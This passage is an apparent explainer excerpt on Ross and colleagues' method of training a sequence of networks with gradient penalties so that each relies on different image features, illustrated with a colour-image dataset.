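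All these penalties require someone to know which features are irrelevant. When nobody does, Ross and colleagues suggest training a series of networks, each with a penalty wherever the previous networks' gradients were largest. On the colour images, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third could use neither and did no better than guessing, though Ross and colleagues caution that the very strong penalty may have contributed. An expert can then choose between the first two, which are accurate for different reasons.
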